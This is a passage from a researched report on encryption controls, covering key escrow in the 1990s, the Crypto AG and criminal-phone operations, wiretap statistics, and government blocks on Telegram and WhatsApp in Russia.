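| August 1995 | Exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits | A copy of the keys with an approved escrow agent |
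| July 1996 | Private companies, instead of federal agencies, could hold the keys | Key recovery systems that met agreed standards |
| October 1996 | Exports of 56-bit products for two years | A commitment to build and sell products with key recovery |
| September 1998 | Exports of 56-bit products | No key recovery |

The 1995 offer was unattractive to foreign customers because they would have had to leave their keys with an American agent until their own government signed an agreement with the United States. Sceptics told the National Research Council that the US government would have little reason to sign quickly while American agents held the keys.

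By 1996 officials preferred the name "key recovery". Bruce McConnell, co-chair of the administration's encryption committee, told Jarvis and Martin that the government marketed it as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption", a 1997 paper by eleven experts, explained that this argument was reasonable for stored files but weak for phone calls.

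The October 1996 offer seemed to succeed at first. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and RSA Data Security, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. A spokeswoman for Vice President Al Gore said the government had "a critical mass of companies willing to work with us".

The companies' motives were less clear. They could export 56-bit products almost immediately, before key recovery was in place. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security joined the alliance, but in September 1997 he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members wanted to help and others only wanted to avoid refusing the government outright.

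The plan also needed the support of foreign governments, because if only American products had key recovery, a German bank could buy from a Swiss company instead. The United States therefore asked the OECD, an organisation of 29 mostly rich countries, to support key recovery in its guidelines on cryptography. France agreed, and Britain did at first, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds.

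The OECD declined to endorse the American plan in the spring of 1997. Kehl and colleagues describe its recommendation as a statement against key escrow, while Jarvis and Martin say only that it did not support the idea. Britain's Labour government, elected that May, also had doubts.

The European Commission was more definite in October. It warned that people who feared monitoring through access to their keys "may prefer remaining in the anonymous off-line world", which would hurt electronic commerce. According to Kehl and colleagues, the Commission also thought key recovery would probably be ineffective. After this, there was little prospect of a system in which American, European and other governments could get keys from one another.

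### Competing explanations for the retreat

Kehl and colleagues emphasise Blaze's finding and the public campaign against Clipper, and call his paper the chip's "final death blow". The paper appeared after a year of opposition from privacy groups, computer scientists and companies. When NIST asked for comments in 1993, only two of the 320 it received were favourable. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed Clipper.

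The government knew about the opposition. After an NSA briefing at Bell Laboratories, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues wrote in *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (1994) that the officials seemed to base much of their understanding of public opinion on postings to internet discussion groups. But the government had adopted Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994 despite the hostile comments, and it pursued other forms of escrow for more than three years after Blaze's paper. His finding may have hastened the end of the chip, but it can hardly explain why the government gave up on escrow. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even if the chip had worked.

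Kehl and colleagues wrote their history to discourage a new attempt at government access, and they thanked Blaze and several other opponents of Clipper for commenting on a draft. They also describe the economic arguments at length, so their account differs from others mainly in emphasis.

To find the main reason the United States dropped its controls, Jarvis and Martin interviewed people who had been involved. They requested 55 interviews and got 11. Four of the interviewees had been officials in the NSA, the White House or the Commerce Department, and two had represented industry. The others were Denning and four people connected with digital rights groups. Jarvis and Martin concluded that the main reason was industry's fear of losing foreign sales.

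McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said that by late 1997 the general feeling in government was "why are we trying to hold back American industry?" Denning also thought industry played perhaps the largest role. William Reinsch, who had been in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, said everybody understood that key escrow would fail if companies didn't want to make it work.

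Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed. He "didn't see industry as being a big influencer" and called the court rulings the "main driver", together with public anger about privacy. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also thought the rulings were influential. But McConnell said nobody had mentioned the cases as material in the policy papers sent to the President.

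The timing does not support George's explanation of the end of key escrow. By late 1997 the government had lost only before Judge Patel, who had suspended her order, and it had won against Karn in another trial court. The courts could have had more influence on the 1999 decision to drop most export controls, because the Ninth Circuit had ruled for Bernstein that May. McConnell's evidence doesn't settle whether they did, because he left the encryption committee in 1997.

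The interviews are limited evidence because they rely on eleven people's memories after more than twenty years. Jarvis and Martin interviewed no former FBI officials and nobody who had worked for Microsoft, although several interviewees considered Microsoft the most powerful lobbyist. Former officials may also prefer to say they gave way to economic arguments rather than admit the policy was unconstitutional or technically unsound. Still, McConnell, Reinsch and Denning had been on the government's side, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate industry's importance.

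### The $35 to $95 billion estimate

Industry succeeded in arguing that foreigners would refuse products with key escrow, but Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim. He suggested that a company selling in Turkey could have left the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts. But companies said it would not work, and "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

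The best-known estimate of what export controls would cost the American economy came from industry's side of the debate. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected a cost of $35 billion to $95 billion over the next five years. The range is wide, and the figure is a forecast of sales that companies might lose, which depends on how much encryption foreigners would have bought and from whom. The same study concluded that the controls were "indefensible", as Kehl and colleagues report.

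Some evidence supported the fear of lost sales, though not the figure. The Commerce Department's advisory committee found in 1998 that many business customers treated encryption as a checklist item and would not buy software without it. Even if this affected only a small share of sales, it gave large companies a reason to keep lobbying.

Foreign competition also changed the intelligence argument. Reinsch said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, the government would rather they bought an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one "that we didn't know anything about". Officials could therefore support easier exports while still aiming to read foreign messages.

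Published encryption influenced policy mainly through the market. Denning said PGP had "no impact at all" on the decision to end key escrow, and McConnell called it "background noise". Officials already expected a few skilled people to have their own encryption. They changed their minds about the policy when it seemed that ordinary customers might get encryption from foreign companies.

### Pressure from Congress

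Congress could also have taken the decision away from the President. In 1996 Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have protected Americans' right to use and sell encryption, prevented mandatory key escrow and relaxed the export controls. He and others reintroduced it several times, and it eventually had 258 sponsors in the House.

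That was a comfortable majority of the 435 members. However, if the President had vetoed the bill and every member had voted, the House would have needed 290 votes to override him, 32 more than the number of sponsors. Other members might have voted to override, but some sponsors might not have, and the Senate would also have needed a two-thirds majority.

In 2003 the researchers Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields argued that the White House retreated because it knew Congress would otherwise end the policy with the SAFE bill. Jarvis and Martin doubt this, because their interviewees gave Congress little weight and nobody could be sure the bill would pass. Jim Dempsey, a former congressional lawyer who later worked for a digital rights group, remembered a "large middle" of members who were not deeply engaged and did not claim to understand the issue.

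Even a bill that doesn't become law can put pressure on a President. By the end, most of the House had publicly supported ending strict controls, so keeping them would have meant continuing to fight both Congress and one of the country's fastest-growing industries. Industry had helped win that support, so its influence is hard to separate from that of Congress.

### How much the government lost

Giving up key escrow may also have seemed less harmful than the FBI had warned. Denning told Jarvis and Martin that in the 1990s the bureau "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto". Blaze points out that in 2010, a decade after the controls ended, American police reported encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never prevented them from getting evidence. He thinks this was because investigators could usually get readable messages or the keys from a computer at one end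 of the conversation.

Jarvis and Martin raise another possibility, that the NSA responded to losing the public argument by investing more in secret methods. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 describe a programme called BULLRUN, which worked to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". A British intelligence document from 2010 described an aggressive NSA effort against internet encryption "for the past decade", so the effort began at about the time the export controls ended.

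One suspected target was Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating the random numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. Someone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however long they are. The *New York Times* reported in 2013 that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had created a weakness in the method. RSA, whose founders and president had fought the controls of the 1990s, had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its encryption toolkit.

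The dates fit the idea that the NSA replaced public controls with secret access, but they do not show that officials planned this when they dropped the controls. The *New York Times* reported in September 1999 that the White House did so despite pressure from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. If that is right, the agencies still thought the controls were worth keeping.

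## What criminals, terrorists and foreign governments have done to get encryption

American intelligence was secretly weakening commercial encryption decades before BULLRUN. Its targets then were foreign governments, which had money, a strong motive and no duty to obey American law. Many of them still lacked encryption that others could not read, so determined users do not always get it. Some terrorists and thousands of drug traffickers also lacked it, in years when anyone could download a strong encryption program for free.

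Very few criminals, terrorists or foreign governments had trouble getting encryption. Some got weak encryption because its designer was incompetent or working for an adversary. Others had strong ciphers but still lost their secrets because the police broke into the company that ran the service or got hold of a phone.

### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military regimes. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in February 2020, using the agencies' internal histories.

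The NSA helped design Crypto AG machines whose output looked properly scrambled but was quick for its analysts to decipher. According to the *Washington Post*, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA deciphered in the 1980s came from the company's machines. Western agencies read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and Argentine ones during the Falklands War of 1982.

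The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of Crypto AG's Western connections and never bought from it. Its customers had warnings. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of its salesmen, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. He did not know that the CIA and the BND owned the company. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. The BND had sold its share by then, but the CIA kept the company until 2018, and some governments continued to buy its machines.

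The CIA and the BND got this access by selling encryption rather than withholding it. If Western countries had refused to supply Iran, it might have found a manufacturer that the NSA did not control. William Reinsch gave a similar reason in the 1990s for letting foreigners buy American products. Crypto AG therefore shows that a determined government can fail to get sound encryption, but it does not show that export controls would have had the same result.

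A foreign ministry today can have its engineers read a program's published source code, which Crypto AG's customers could not do with a sealed machine. Even good engineers may miss a weakness or have their advice ignored. Companies kept using Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard, for years after researchers warned in 2007 that it could hide a weakness.

### Terrorist groups

Nothing made public suggests that encryption was important to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers and their organisers used ordinary email, phone calls and meetings, and disguised their meaning with code words. The leading hijacker and one of the organisers referred to the targets as university subjects. Within days of the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law giving the government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea about a month later.

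In 2007 a propaganda group that supported al-Qaeda released an encryption program called Mujahideen Secrets. It offered the ciphers that had been candidates to replace DES as the American government's standard, and experts had studied those ciphers in public for years. Zimmermann had predicted that outlaws would be able to do this. But users had to trust whoever had built their copy, and having the program on a computer was much stronger evidence of sympathy for al-Qaeda than having PGP.

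According to The Register's *BA jihadist relied on Jesus-era encryption* (2011), Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen, urged Rajib Karim to use the program. Karim was a computer specialist at British Airways, and al-Awlaki wanted his help in attacking aircraft. Karim refused to use it because he thought it must be less secure if non-believers knew about it, whereas cryptographers believe that encryption is more secure when it is publicly known.

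Karim's contacts in Bangladesh had rejected PGP as well. They had invented their own system, which ran in an Excel spreadsheet, and most of the messages in the case against him were encrypted with it. The underlying cipher replaced each letter with another, as Julius Caesar's did and as newspaper cipher puzzles do.

Information Age's *BA IT worker used most sophisticated encryption ever seen*, by contrast, repeated a claim that no terrorist had used better techniques. The Register relied partly on Duncan Campbell, a writer who had been an expert witness for the defence and had a reason to play down Karim's techniques. Both accounts may be partly right, because Karim used PGP to protect stored files, and the judge praised the police for getting through "five or more layers of protection". According to Softpedia's *Email Decryption Effort Leads to Conviction of British Airways Terrorist Supporter*,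 the police took nine months to decrypt 300 emails from his computer. They probably spent little of that time on the letter substitution.

The National's *British Airways worker guilty of airline bomb plot* quotes one message in which al-Awlaki asked whether Karim's people could get "a package, or a person with a package" onto a flight to the United States. A London jury convicted Karim in 2011, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years. Karim was an IT professional who owned a copy of PGP and knew how to use it, but he and his friends left their messages easier to read than any export control could have made them.

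The attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, which killed 130 people, are harder to interpret. One of the attackers at the Bataclan concert hall sent an accomplice in Belgium an ordinary text message saying they were starting. Police found the phone in a nearby bin. Someone had installed the messaging app Telegram on it that day, but investigators recovered no Telegram messages. The wider network did use encryption. Three months before the attacks, a Frenchman who had trained in Syria under one of the organisers told interrogators that the group had given him an encryption program on a memory stick.

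Encrypted messages may therefore have helped the Paris attackers plan, though the published evidence does not show how much. They also changed phones often, which makes surveillance harder whether or not messages are encrypted.

### Phones made for criminals

Many drug traffickers used free encryption, while others paid a specialist company for a phone with its own private messaging network. Police across Europe learned far more about the phone buyers than about the traffickers who used ordinary apps.

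EncroChat charged about €1,000 for a modified Android phone and €1,500 for each six months of service, so a customer paid around €4,000 in the first year. *A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that EncroChat's messaging was based on the Signal protocol, a published method that Signal and WhatsApp also use. Nobody is known to have broken that protocol. The French police did not need to, because one company supplied the phones, the software and the service, and anyone who got inside its systems could reach all its customers.

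According to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023), French gendarmes began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones on members of criminal gangs, and they discovered that the company ran servers in France. (Eurojust is the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors.) The gendarmes eventually installed a "technical device" that gave them users' messages despite the encryption. On 13 June 2020 the company realised what had happened and told all its customers to throw away their phones immediately, according to Eurojust (2020).

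Sky ECC was a larger service, operated from the United States and Canada with servers in Europe. Eurojust reported that its customers, more than a fifth of whom were in Belgium and the Netherlands, sent about three million messages a day. From mid-February 2021 until raids on 9 March, police could follow the conversations of about 70,000 users in real time.

Sky ECC's whole network would have carried only about 70 million messages in those three weeks or so. Belgian police say they have more than a billion, so most must be older messages that encryption had hidden only for a time.

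The FBI ran the third service, ANOM, itself. After it closed Phantom Secure, a Canadian phone company, in 2018, it recruited one of the employees as an informant and used that person as the front for a new company, according to American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*. It then manipulated well-known criminals into making the phones popular. Each phone sent a hidden copy of every message to a server in another country, which passed it on to the FBI. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, compares this method to a blind carbon copy in an email.

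ANOM's distributors did not know this. They advertised the phones as "built by criminals for criminals". One of them, Seyyed Hossein Hosseini, told other distributors about weaknesses in Sky ECC, and another, Aurangzeb Ayub, contrasted ANOM with rivals that the police had already closed. Both later pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy, according to *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California). *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases* (Belga News Agency) reports the results of the Sky ECC prosecutions in Belgium.

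| Service | Users | Messages police obtained | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | Over 60,000 | Over 115 million | 6,558 arrests by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | About 170,000 | Over 1 billion | Over 1,200 convictions in Belgium alone |
| ANOM | Over 12,000 phones | Over 27 million | About 1,200 arrests by February 2025 |

Police made about one arrest for every nine EncroChat users and about one for every ten ANOM phones. The true share of users arrested is probably lower, since police also arrested people who only appeared in the messages. Most customers have therefore apparently stayed out of prison, even though their encryption failed. Some lived in countries that were unlikely to arrest them, and others were minor figures. Police also had more messages than they could read. Almost two years after the Sky ECC raids, Eric Snoeck, the head of Belgium's federal judicial police, said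 investigators had used only "a relatively small proportion" of the evidence (Taipei Times, 2023).

Like the ministries that dealt with Crypto AG, these customers could not examine what they were buying, so they relied on the price, the sales talk and the recommendations of other criminals. A trafficker who used a free, widely examined app would have had fewer features designed for him, but he would not have shared a supplier with 60,000 other people whom the police wanted to catch.

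### Where the users went next

Each time the police closed one of these services, its users had to find a replacement. When Phantom Secure closed, its approximately 20,000 users looked for alternatives such as Sky ECC and EncroChat, according to Courthouse News. Eurojust says many EncroChat users then moved to Sky ECC, where police were reading their messages again within eight months.

The closure of Sky ECC drove new users to ANOM, an encrypted phone service that the FBI secretly ran. Associated Press reporters Corder, Perry and Spagat cite court documents showing that ANOM had 3,000 active users until then and about 9,000 three months later. Even if every new user came from Sky ECC, they were less than 4% of Sky ECC's 170,000 customers. Nobody has published figures on where the rest went.

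Later operations caught fewer people at a time. In September 2024 police closed Ghost, another service for criminals, and made 51 arrests (Eurojust, *51 arrests in wide-scale operation to take down encrypted communication platform*, 2024). That December they closed MATRIX, an invitation-only service that ran on more than 40 servers. Police read its traffic for three months and obtained 2.3 million messages, about 2% of the EncroChat total (Eurojust, *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals*).

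Europol said in a statement, reprinted in Albanian Daily News' *Global Coalition Takes Down New Criminal Communication Platform*, that criminals were moving to less established services, tools built only for criminals, and popular apps. It said they were using several at once so that one police operation could not expose everything. Europol adds in its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) that ordinary apps have so many users that criminals can "blend in" among them. The police have less to gain from closing a service if its customers no longer depend on it.

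Illegal markets on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations, have similarly recovered from police closures, though the trade has become less convenient. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the latest edition of its internet crime assessment, reports that police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025. A new market called BlackOps opened in July with about 42,000 items for sale, and had almost 64,000 by the end of November. However, Europol also found that markets now close before they can attract many users, and that customers distrust them.

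The comparison with messaging is a loose one, because a customer can change markets by himself.

These cases don't show what share of the 900 suspects in the earlier example would leave an app that the police could read. EncroChat's customers had to leave because the service had closed, and they had already paid thousands of euros for secrecy. A street dealer who learned that police could read his free messaging app could keep using it. National blocks on messaging apps, which also affect ordinary users, are better evidence of how such people behave.

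### What the wiretap figures leave out

The United States is unusual in publishing how often encryption hinders its wiretaps. In 2025, police encountered encryption in 296 federal wiretaps and could not read the messages in 269 of them, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. In state wiretaps, they encountered it in 229 and could not read the messages in 217. The table compares the combined federal and state totals with those for 2010 (cited by Blaze), 2015 (from The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption*, 2016) and 2024 (from U.S. Courts).

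| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Police could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 (0.2%) | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 (0.3%) | At least 4 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 (26%) | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 (30%) | 486 |

The 2025 figure of 30% of wiretaps with encryption is probably too low, because prosecutors had sent in no details for 329 of the authorised wiretaps. Leaving those out raises the share to 37%.

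Blaze was right in 2011 that encryption hardly ever stopped a wiretap, but that is no longer true. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people in April 2016. Strong encryption was just as available in 2010, so the rise since 2015 in wiretaps stopped by encryption fits the defenders' view that default settings matter more than what determined users can obtain.

The counts cannot show how many suspects use encryption, because police choose whom to wiretap. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said in 2015 that the low figures were misleading. If agents expected a suspect to use an encrypted device, she said, "they're not going to pursue it" (The Intercept, *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories*, 2015).

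Suppose that 60 of 100 suspects encrypt their messages, and that agents recognise 40 of them in advance and don't wiretap them. The agents tap the other 60 suspects and find encryption on 20 of the lines, so the official figure is 33%, although the true share is 60%. If agents become better at guessing, the official figure falls even though suspects are encrypting as much as before.

Nobody counts the wiretaps that agents decide not to request, so Hess's explanation is hard to test. The number of authorised wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, which is what she would predict. But the fall had other causes, at least recently. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) says the total fell by 24% in 2025. The Drug Enforcement Administration accounted for much of this, and said it had cleared a backlog of old cases in 2024. Homeland Security investigators blamed government shutdowns, staff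 losses and new priorities.

Selection can also bias the figures in the other direction. American judges approve a wiretap only if ordinary methods have failed or seem unlikely to work, and suspects who have already defeated those methods are probably more careful than most. In 2025, 83% of wiretap applications involved drugs.

An investigation can still succeed when a wiretap picks up encrypted messages, because the suspect may also make ordinary calls on the same phone. The official counts do not separate such cases from those in which police could read nothing. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3% more than the year before.

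In *Going dark?*, Hartel and van Wegberg (2021) compared conviction rates in a sample of 1,345 Dutch criminal judgments from 2015 to 2020. Courts convicted 93.4% of defendants who had used special encrypted phones, 94.8% of those who had used WhatsApp, and 91.9% of those who had used neither but whom police had wiretapped or investigated by similar means. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

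Encryption still created extra work for the police. They used phone taps, location data or similar powers in 80% of the cases with special phones, compared with 60% of the WhatsApp cases. They could also use evidence that encryption does not hide. In one case, records from phone masts showed that two defendants' phones had travelled together from Eindhoven to Amsterdam, where police stopped both men.

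But Dutch prosecutors normally bring a case only when they have enough evidence, so the sample would not include any suspect whom encryption protected completely. Hartel and van Wegberg asked the Netherlands Forensic Institute about such cases and found that no figures were publicly available. Their study shows that Dutch courts can convict people who use encryption, but they acknowledge that it cannot show how many investigations encryption stopped. Europol has asked EU countries to collect examples, according to Computer Weekly.

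### The police reply

Police do not accept that breaking into a few criminal phone companies makes up for losing access to ordinary messages. In *Digital Shadows* (Police Chief Magazine, September 2025), Quentin Faure says that covert surveillance and tools for extracting data from phones take a lot of money and staff, and that many criminal services are still running. Police can often read messages from an ordinary app once they have the suspect's phone, but by then they have usually arrested him. Faure argues that they need live messages to intercept drugs and prevent murders. The FBI says that reading ANOM messages helped it prevent more than 150 threats to life.

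Police operations against encrypted phone networks require many officers and can lead to years of work. According to Computer Weekly's *Three years on EncroChat cryptophone hack nets 6500 arrests*, 100 French gendarmes worked full-time on the EncroChat investigation at its peak. More than 9,000 officers took part in the ANOM raids. In July 2026, more than five years after police closed Sky ECC, prosecutors from the Balkans met their French colleagues in Paris to discuss new cases based on its messages, according to Eurojust (2026).

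That long delay also weakens the police argument a little. The Belgian police had a billion readable messages and too few people to work through them, so more access would not have helped much without more detectives. But Faure mainly wants live wiretaps on individual named suspects, which take much less work.

Police in some countries can already read live messages by secretly putting software on a suspect's phone that reads each message before the app encrypts it. German law allows this, but Klauser, Albert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* that while telephone companies must help with an ordinary wiretap, the law does not require anyone to help the police get into a phone. In June 2025 Germany's constitutional court struck down the power for some offences, because breaking into a device is a more serious intrusion than tapping a line. The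 Dutch police hacked into suspects' systems only eight times in 2019, the first year a new law let them do it.

Operations against a whole service raise a different legal problem. The lawyer Christian Lödden told Computer Weekly that the Sky ECC operation had put 170,000 devices under surveillance without specific grounds to suspect each user, and compared it to "fishing with dynamite". France's supreme court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether French law on challenging such evidence conflicts with European law. If the EU court finds a conflict, prosecutors in several countries may have trouble with similar cases.

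Faure would require ordinary messaging companies to give investigators readable messages on legal request. This would reach suspects who never bought a special phone, who probably far outnumber those who did. It would have done little against EncroChat's customers, who had paid for phones that didn't depend on such companies. Hartel and van Wegberg would rather leave ordinary apps alone and have police keep watching the criminal suppliers. That approach works best when many criminals use the same supplier, and Europol's reports suggest that fewer now do.

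## What happens when governments block or sanction software already in use

When a government blocks an ordinary app, each user can decide whether continuing to use it is worth the trouble. Russia, China and the United States have all acted against popular software in the past fifteen years. They used app stores, filtered networks and large platforms, which barely existed in the 1990s. France had earlier tried to restrict encryption at home without these tools.

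### France's licences for private encryption

French law, unlike American law, restricted the use of encryption at home as well as its export. France had classed cipher equipment as war material since 1939. Under a 1990 law, anyone who used encryption to keep messages secret needed permission from the prime minister's office, while a product that only confirmed a sender's identity or detected tampering needed just a declaration. Using PGP without permission was therefore illegal in France, though people there could download it as easily as people in Britain.

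In 1996 the French parliament added an exception for people who left their keys with an approved third party, an arrangement much like the key recovery that the US government was promoting. Decrees in 1998 freed encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. In January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, abandoned this approach. He said the 1996 law severely restricted encryption without letting the authorities fight crime effectively, and that people needed encryption as protection against electronic spying. The government raised the limit to 128 bits that March, and a 2004 law let everyone use encryption freely.

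Nobody seems to have measured how many people obeyed the French law. Businesses apparently did to some extent. Lotus made a separate French edition of Notes, and Netcraft's 2002 survey found short public keys on a larger share of secure sites in France than in Britain. Anyone could check a website's key from outside, but French officials could not see what people ran on their home computers. The French record therefore can't show how many ordinary people the law discouraged, or whether it affected any determined users.

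### Telegram in Russia, 2018 to 2020

Anyone who had a copy of PGP could use it without outside help. A messaging app usually reaches its users through a store run by Apple or Google, and it needs its owner's servers and an internet provider's network to deliver messages. A government can give orders to the store or the provider even if the app's owner is abroad and refuses to cooperate.

Russia's first large attempt failed. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block Telegram because it would not give the FSB, the security service, the means to decrypt users' messages. (Telegram uses end-to-end encryption only in its optional "secret chats".) Telegram was using servers rented from Amazon and Google, whose internet addresses also served many other customers. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, had providers block more than 15 million addresses at the peak, and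 online shops and other businesses unconnected to Telegram stopped working.

Most Russians could still use Telegram during the block, and government departments kept posting on it. Roskomnadzor lifted the block in June 2020, saying that Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, was willing to help fight terrorism and extremism. Durov put the number of Russian users at about 30 million, roughly twice the usual estimates from before the block. He had reason to give a high figure, but nobody seriously claimed that the audience had shrunk.

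A 2019 Russian law made internet providers install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, controls centrally. The equipment is designed to identify a service from its traffic, so the regulator no longer depends on lists of addresses. It can also slow a service down instead of blocking it. When Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter in March 2021, it mistakenly slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com too, because it targeted every web address containing "t.co", the domain Twitter uses for shortened links.

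### Russia's restrictions since 2024

Roskomnadzor blocked Signal in August 2024 and restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram a year later. It began restricting all of WhatsApp in stages at the end of 2025 and slowing Telegram in February 2026, according to *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026). By June 2026, neither app worked in Russia without a VPN, which many people use to reach blocked sites.

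This time the government also had a replacement, a state-backed messenger called Max that does not use end-to-end encryption. The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026) reports that Max launched in spring 2025 and by law comes installed on every smartphone and computer sold in Russia. Channels Television's *Apple Removes Russia's State-Backed Messenger From App Store* (2026) reports that the authorities also forced civil servants, state companies and schools to move their communications to Max.

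The table shows how many million people used each app. The January figures are calculated from the percentage changes Antipov gives for January to May. The June figures are from the research company Mediascope, as reported by Проскура (2026) in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*.

| App | Daily, January 2026 | Daily, May | Daily, June | Monthly, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
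| Telegram | about 79 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 75.7 |
| WhatsApp | about 45 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 63.5 |
| Max | about 50 | 68.6 | 69 | 86.2 |

Telegram lost more than half of its daily users in five months, and WhatsApp, already restricted in January, lost nearly half. No block in 2018 caused a comparable loss. Yet 35 million people still opened Telegram every day, more than the total number of Russian users Durov had claimed in 2020.

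Filtering was only one of the causes. Officials also shut down mobile internet in large cities, which made every foreign app less useful. Max would have grown even without the blocks because teachers and civil servants had to use it. None of these figures covers Signal, which people with the most to hide might prefer.

CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports contrasting estimates by the analytics firm Digital Budget, which counts people who use an app on an Android device at least once a month. By this measure, WhatsApp fell from 82 million users in September 2025 to 57.9 million a year later, but Telegram rose from 91 million to 114 million.

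That is hard to reconcile with Mediascope's 75.7 million for Telegram in June, which covers all phones and computers. Russia has only about 146 million people, so Digital Budget may be counting some of them more than once. Part of the difference is between daily and monthly use. On an average day in June, 47% of Telegram's monthly users opened it, compared with 80% of Max's. Someone who used to open Telegram every day and now opens it only on Sundays is missing from most of the daily counts but still included in the monthly one.

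Users may also be adapting. Digital Budget found that WhatsApp's audience grew by 1.7% in July 2026 and 4.4% in August, the first increases in a year, before slipping by 0.5% in September. Antipov's *Заблокированные, но живее всех живых* (2026) reports that Instagram and Discord, which Russia had blocked earlier, were gaining users while Telegram and WhatsApp lost them. If Telegram and WhatsApp follow the same course, their losses will have been largest at the start, in early 2026.

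### Who stayed

The Russian figures support the case for controls better than any evidence from the 1990s. Roughly half the daily users of two very popular apps stopped opening them every day once they became a nuisance to use, and many now use Max, a messenger without end-to-end encryption. Most people joined Max because their child's school used it, whether or not they believed it was safe.

But the figures count users and don't show which conversations take place on each app. The daily audiences of the three apps in June add up to 128 million, which is close to the whole population over 12, so many people must use more than one. Someone who talks to the school on Max and to her sister on Telegram has lost very little privacy. If users generally divide their messages this way, the government has gained access to the conversations it had least reason to read.

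The data also don't distinguish determined users from ordinary ones. Everyone who still opens Telegram has gone to some trouble, but that trouble was small enough for 35 million people, a quarter of the country, and they are not all willing to spend heavily or take serious risks for privacy. An opposition activist, a drug dealer and a teenager following a football channel each count as one user, and nobody has published figures on what suspects did. Telegram is a news source as well as a messenger, so many of the people who stayed may hardly send messages.

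### What the Russian blocks cost

Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026) reports that Russia's draft budget allots nearly 60 billion rubles over three years to the filtering system, about $770 million at the July 2026 exchange rate. Two years earlier, the government planned to spend 32 billion over the same period, and nobody has explained the increase. Separately, The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN и контента* (2026) puts the regulator's spending on machine-learning filtering at 2.27 billion rubles.

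Sixty billion rubles over three years is less than $2 a year for each resident, which a government that wants to control its network can easily afford. The money pays for blocking websites as well as messengers. The budget does not include losses to other people. Average time online fell from 256 to 243 minutes a day in the spring of 2026, according to Antipov, and advertisers had to pay more to reach each customer.

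The government also keeps needing further measures. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the digital ministry wanted to make mobile internet much more expensive for people who use VPNs, and that there were plans to put companies' internal networks under FSB oversight. Companies depend on VPNs too, so the authorities can't ban the technology outright. Коммерсантъ's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026) reports that in July the FSB charged Durov in his absence with assisting terrorism. The same article counts 16 countries that have restricted Telegram at some point.

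### China

China has filtered its internet for much longer. No reliable public count exists of people who use blocked messaging apps there, but two studies of how users of other services respond to filtering help explain the Russian figures.

William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), examined what happened when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Instagram lost many of its Chinese users, but millions of others who were used to it got VPNs to keep using it. Many of them then also joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier and which they had apparently not sought out before.

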